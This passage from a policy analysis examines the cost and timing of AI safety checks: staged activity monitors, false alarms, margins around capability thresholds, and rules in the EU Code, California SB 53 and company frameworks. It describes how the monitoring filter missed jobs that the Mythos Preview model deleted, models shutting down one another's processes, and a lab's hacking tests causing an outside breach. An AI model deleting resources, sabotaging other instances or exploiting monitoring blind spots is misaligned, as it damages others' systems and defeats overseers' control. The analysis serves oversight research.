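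The system saves money by working in stages. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. Suppose a detector costs $1 per task and flags 5% of tasks, while an investigation costs $100. The two stages together would cost an average of $1 + 0.05 × $100 = $6 per task, compared with $100 if every task were investigated.

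The saving comes with lower sensitivity, because a problem has to set off both stages. If each stage catches 90% of the real problems that reach it, the system catches 81%. A separate check that can raise an alarm by itself catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. Filtering after the first stage caused Anthropic's monitoring to miss the computing jobs that Mythos Preview deleted.

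When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An ambiguous false alarm can therefore stop an expensive training run.

At a price of roughly 20%, monitoring $1 million of model activity costs about $200,000. If monitoring prevents 80% of the losses from serious incidents, it saves money overall when the expected loss without it is more than $250,000. If each incident costs $10 million, which is within the range that experts gave for investigating the Hugging Face breach, that threshold is a 2.5% chance of an incident per $1 million of unmonitored activity. Including the cost of false alarms would raise the threshold. Including the research delays and harm to other organisations that incidents cause would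 lower it, probably by more.

Developers can also spend some of the budget on making a model easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's written reasoning is much more effective than looking only at its actions and answers. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

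Other checks mainly take staff time and cause delay. Anthropic has published a few figures for these, but they help little in dividing a budget without an estimate of how many problems each check prevented.

### Where the model breaks down

The two-check model works only for kinds of fault that the developer can anticipate. Both checks may have almost no chance of catching something that nobody has thought of. For example, probably nobody would have budgeted for a test of whether copies of Mythos 5 would shut down one another's processes. In the main example, running both checks leaves a 2% chance that a fault reaches users. If a quarter of all faults are of unknown kinds that neither check can detect, that chance rises to 6.5%, and even perfecting both checks for the known kinds would only reduce it to 5%. A developer should therefore reserve some money for open-ended work, such as audits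 without a fixed list of faults and close observation of real use, even though it can't calculate the return in advance.

The formula is also less useful when an escape could be catastrophic. With a large enough *H*, almost any check appears to be worth almost any price, which doesn't help divide a fixed budget. The developer can instead compare how many escapes each check prevents per unit of cost. In the main example, adding the early check lowers the chance of an escape by 2 percentage points for a cost of 1.4, including false alarms. Adding the late one lowers it by 8 points for a cost of 20. The early check prevents more escapes per unit of cost, but the late one prevents four times as many in total.

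Even then, the remaining 2% may be far too high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million has the same average loss as a certain loss of a thousand, but a company or a society may be able to recover from only the smaller loss. When no affordable combination of checks makes the risk acceptable, the developer should restrict or cancel the release, an option that a formula for dividing a testing budget doesn't include.

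Finally, checks often protect people who don't pay for them. Hugging Face, for example, suffered its breach in July 2026 because OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills. If a developer bears only a tenth of the harm from an escape and counts only its own losses, *H* falls from 1,000 to 100. The early check is still worth 4.1 to the developer, but the late check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (100 − 50) − 20 = −16. The developer would save money by dropping the late check, even though it is worth 56 when everyone's losses count. With these numbers, the developer has to bear at least 30% of the harm before the late check pays for itself. A company looking only at its own costs is therefore most likely to cut late checks, and liability or outside requirements can make the most difference there.

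## When to check during training: intervals, trigger points and margins

A developer can't run its most expensive tests every day of a training run, so most published plans have two levels. The developer runs a cheap, mostly automated check at set points. If the score reaches an alert line, the developer runs a full evaluation, with experts, tools and a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities. Checking more often lets the developer set the alert line closer to the level of ability it considers dangerous, but only up to a point, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm. Current rules mostly follow this design but let companies choose the intervals.

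A *trigger point* is a preset amount of compute, time or capability at which the developer must run a check. A *safety margin* is the distance between the alert line and the danger level.

### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose a check puts a model just below the alert line, so training continues. The model could still reach the danger level before anyone steps in, for four reasons:

1. It keeps improving until the next check.
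2. It improves further while the full evaluation runs, unless the developer pauses training.
3. It could already do more than the check showed, because the testers didn't find the best prompts or tools. This difference is the elicitation gap.
4. Its score was too low by chance.

In the worst case all four add up, so the developer needs

margin = growth between checks + growth during the full evaluation + elicitation gap + measurement error

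Suppose a model gains 5 points on a hacking test each time its training compute doubles, and the developer considers 70 points dangerous. The developer runs a check after every two doublings, so the model gains 10 points between checks. The developer pauses training during the full evaluation, so the model gains 0 points in that time. With an elicitation gap of 4 points and a measurement error of 3, the margin is 10 + 0 + 4 + 3 = 17 points, and the alert line belongs at 53.

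If the developer checks at every doubling instead, the model gains only 5 points between checks, so the margin falls to 12 and the trigger point rises to 58. But frequent checks reduce only the growth between checks, so even constant checking would leave a margin of 7. To reduce the margin further, the developer needs better elicitation or a more precise test.

A narrower margin lets the developer train for longer before it has to run a full evaluation. The score reaches the trigger point at about a tenth of the compute needed to reach 70 if the margin is 17, and at about a fifth if the margin is 12.

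The margin also depends on whether training pauses for the full evaluation. If training continues and compute grows by half in that time, the model gains about 3 more points, and the margin for fourfold intervals rises from 17 to 20 points.

The weakest assumption is steady growth. Some abilities appear quickly. Models have gained the ability to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt over roughly a fivefold increase in compute. A sudden gain of 20 points between two checks would exceed a 17-point margin. Frequent checks give some protection against a wrong estimate of the growth rate. If the model actually gains 8 points per doubling of compute, the margin is 6 points too low with checks at every fourfold increase in compute, but only 3 points too low with checks at every doubling.

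### The price of frequent checks

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table extends this example to a run in which compute doubles ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase.

| Compute increase between checks | Number of checks | Margin needed | Chance of at least one false alarm |
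|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2 | 32 | 10% |
| Fourfold | 5 | 17 | 23% |
| Twofold | 10 | 12 | 40% |
| 1.4-fold | 20 | 9.5 | 64% |

Increasing the number of checks from five to ten reduces the margin by 5 points, but increasing it to twenty reduces the margin by only another 2.5 and makes a false alarm more likely than not.

A false alarm here leads to a full evaluation. If that takes two weeks and training stops in the meantime, false alarms from ten checks will delay each run by an average of one week. That delay could easily cost more than the checks. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in ten checks to 5%, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per check. It could also confirm each alarm with a second quick test before stopping the run. If the second test is independent and has the same 5% false alarm rate, the chance of a false pause over ten checks falls to about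 2.5%, though the second test will sometimes fail to confirm a real warning.

In practice the checks aren't independent, because successive checkpoints are versions of the same model and are often tested on the same questions. A test that wrongly raises an alarm at one checkpoint may well do so again at the next, so false alarms cluster and the chance of at least one is below 40%. Misses cluster too, so a test that misses a problem at one checkpoint may well miss it again at the next.

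The false alarm rate also rises as the model's score approaches the line. A model that scores 20 is very unlikely to reach a line at 53 by chance, but one that scores 51 could easily do so. A developer can therefore check often early on with little risk of stopping the run unnecessarily, and use its more careful tests once the score is close to the line.

### A template that starts cheap

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* applies this idea to whole companies. It is a template for developers whose models are still behind the most advanced ones. Such a developer can rely on low-cost benchmarks as long as three conditions hold:

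- its models score below a set level on tests of general ability
- they score well below human experts and leading models on tests related to dangerous abilities
- the developer hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data

METR leaves the exact scores blank but gives reference points. For example, human experts score 79% on one set of questions about laboratory protocols, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The developer should set its own threshold significantly below both.

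Once any of the conditions fails, the developer has to start full evaluations. It repeats them at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one it fully evaluated. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

The six-month rule exists because better tools, prompts and post-training can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Compute triggers can also catch bad habits late. In a 100-day run that uses the same amount of compute each day, the last few doublings end on days 25, 50 and 100. If the model starts learning a bad habit from a faulty task on day 51, a developer who checks only at doublings won't look again until the run is over. Bad habits don't depend on how much compute has doubled, so developers need to check for them on a schedule set in days, or monitor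 continuously.

After a full evaluation, the developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which must show that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation must approve it, and the developer may not train beyond the approved amount. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is good enough for the model's abilities, it must also stop further work on its most advanced models. A developer that keeps training during those four weeks should set a margin that includes the model's expected growth in ability.

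### The EU Code and state law

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, has two levels of evaluation. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The lower level consists of "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which companies run at trigger points throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses when it runs, or what tools and permissions it has. This range of options is useful because a model's risk can increase without further training, for example when it is given internet access. The company has to describe and justify its choice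 of trigger points, and poor results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

The company must carry out the full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If it deliberately changes a model, it must finish any new assessment the change requires before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include models that haven't changed and models that a more capable one will replace within a month.

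The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These three factors closely match the terms in the formula above. The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail or that people get around, so a developer whose model is acceptable only because of a filter needs to add a term for that risk.

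But the Code gives no minimum interval and no number for the margin. A company could choose a few widely spaced trigger points and still offer a plausible justification. Whether the rules lead to frequent checks will depend largely on how closely the AI Office examines those justifications.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't fix how often they must test a model during training. The text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

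A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage precise promises, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a commitment to test at every doubling of compute.

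### Anthropic's move from intervals to reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also included a buffer, meant to ensure that the tests gave warning while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in compute away. In the illustration above, a sixfold increase is worth about 13 points, which covers the 10 points of growth between checks but leaves only 3 of the 7 points needed for the elicitation gap and measurement error.

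The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the policy's first year. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

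Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. If a model gains 1 point a month, the longer interval adds 3 points to the margin, so the change makes sense only if better elicitation narrows the gap between measured and actual capability by more than 3 points. Anthropic could have avoided much of this trade-off by running quick tests every three months and careful ones every six.

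An alert threshold is of little use once tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed it. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and said the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It therefore decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

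Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version as of 2 December (Anthropic, 2026) is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its main deadlines are for reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

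The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed, which matters because frequent tests protect people less if the company may go ahead after a bad result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic would still delay development under certain conditions, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

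### OpenAI and Google

The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" danger level, and during development if it reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This is much looser than a test at every doubling. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations to find scores that suggest a model has reached a new level of risk, and experts then examine the evidence more closely. OpenAI treats the results of its elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In some cases where it couldn't rule out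 that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. This is a safety margin, but it has no number that outsiders could check.

Astra, the model whose hacking ability contributed to OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, shows why capability growth during the full evaluation matters. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later on 1 September, confirmed that it had. In the meantime, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also put smaller training runs and evaluations ahead of its largest planned reinforcement learning run, to gather more evidence that the models were behaving well. If OpenAI had continued at full speed, it could have had a considerably more capable model by the time it confirmed Astra's level.

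OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI is still working on the framework for this.

Google has added something close to a formal alert line. Google DeepMind's framework centers on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced tracked tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google is already using the lower tiers, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate assessments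 for the two levels in its section on those weapons. A lower tier gives useful warning only if Google tests often enough to notice when a model enters it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The existing rules cover a model's internal use, before or without a public release, to very different degrees:

| Rule | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Lighter-touch evaluations throughout development, but the only fixed point for a full assessment is before market release |
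| California's Senate Bill 53 | A published framework that covers internal use, and regular summaries of any assessments |
| Anthropic's policy | An analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development for models at the Critical level |
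| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Assessment "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| METR's template | A safety case before internal use of a model that could automate AI research |

Anthropic's policy is unusually specific about which internal models its Risk Reports must cover. They include, at a minimum, any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis runs from when Anthropic decides that a model poses greater risks, not from when staff start using it. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's serious incidents involved early versions, so an analysis published 30 days in would have come too late to prevent many of them. Holding a model back for a short review before wide internal use, as in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, addresses this early period more directly.

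### Fixed intervals or flexibility

Outside assessments of the company frameworks have been fairly critical. METR compared twelve in December 2025 and found that nine addressed how often to run evaluations, though not necessarily by committing to a strict timetable. The frameworks from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA didn't address it.

Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve companies against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The part most relevant to evaluation frequency is "risk treatment", which includes continuous monitoring of results against thresholds. The median for that part was 21%, and a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%. These scores are only rough measures of how well companies time their checks, because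 that part also covers safeguards. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and are based on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

Critics mainly complain that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A fixed interval is easy to check. Anthropic could report that it was three days late in 2024 only because its policy had set a date. Critics also want safety cases to cover development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, which on a narrow reading leaves out training.

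Companies reply that the science is changing too fast for rigid rules. Anthropic concluded from its first year that it needed more flexibility, and its experience with rushed elicitation is a fair argument against short deadlines for difficult tests. Companies also want to avoid repeating work. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad group of models, and under the Code a company need not redo earlier assessments that still apply. Reusing an assessment is reasonable for two nearly identical models, but riskier when a small change in training or tools has altered how a model behaves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle, and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

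The companies' objections are much stronger for full evaluations than for automated checks. A careful study of whether a model could help build a weapon needs time, and a deadline can make it worse. Automated checks take little staff time and can run on every checkpoint, so companies could commit to fixed, public trigger points for them, including one before a model first gets powerful tools or a wider group of users. They could keep the timing of full evaluations flexible, provided that they pause training or restrict access until the evaluation is finished. If they also published their estimates of growth, elicitation gap and measurement error, outsiders could see whether a company that tests less often has widened its margin to match.
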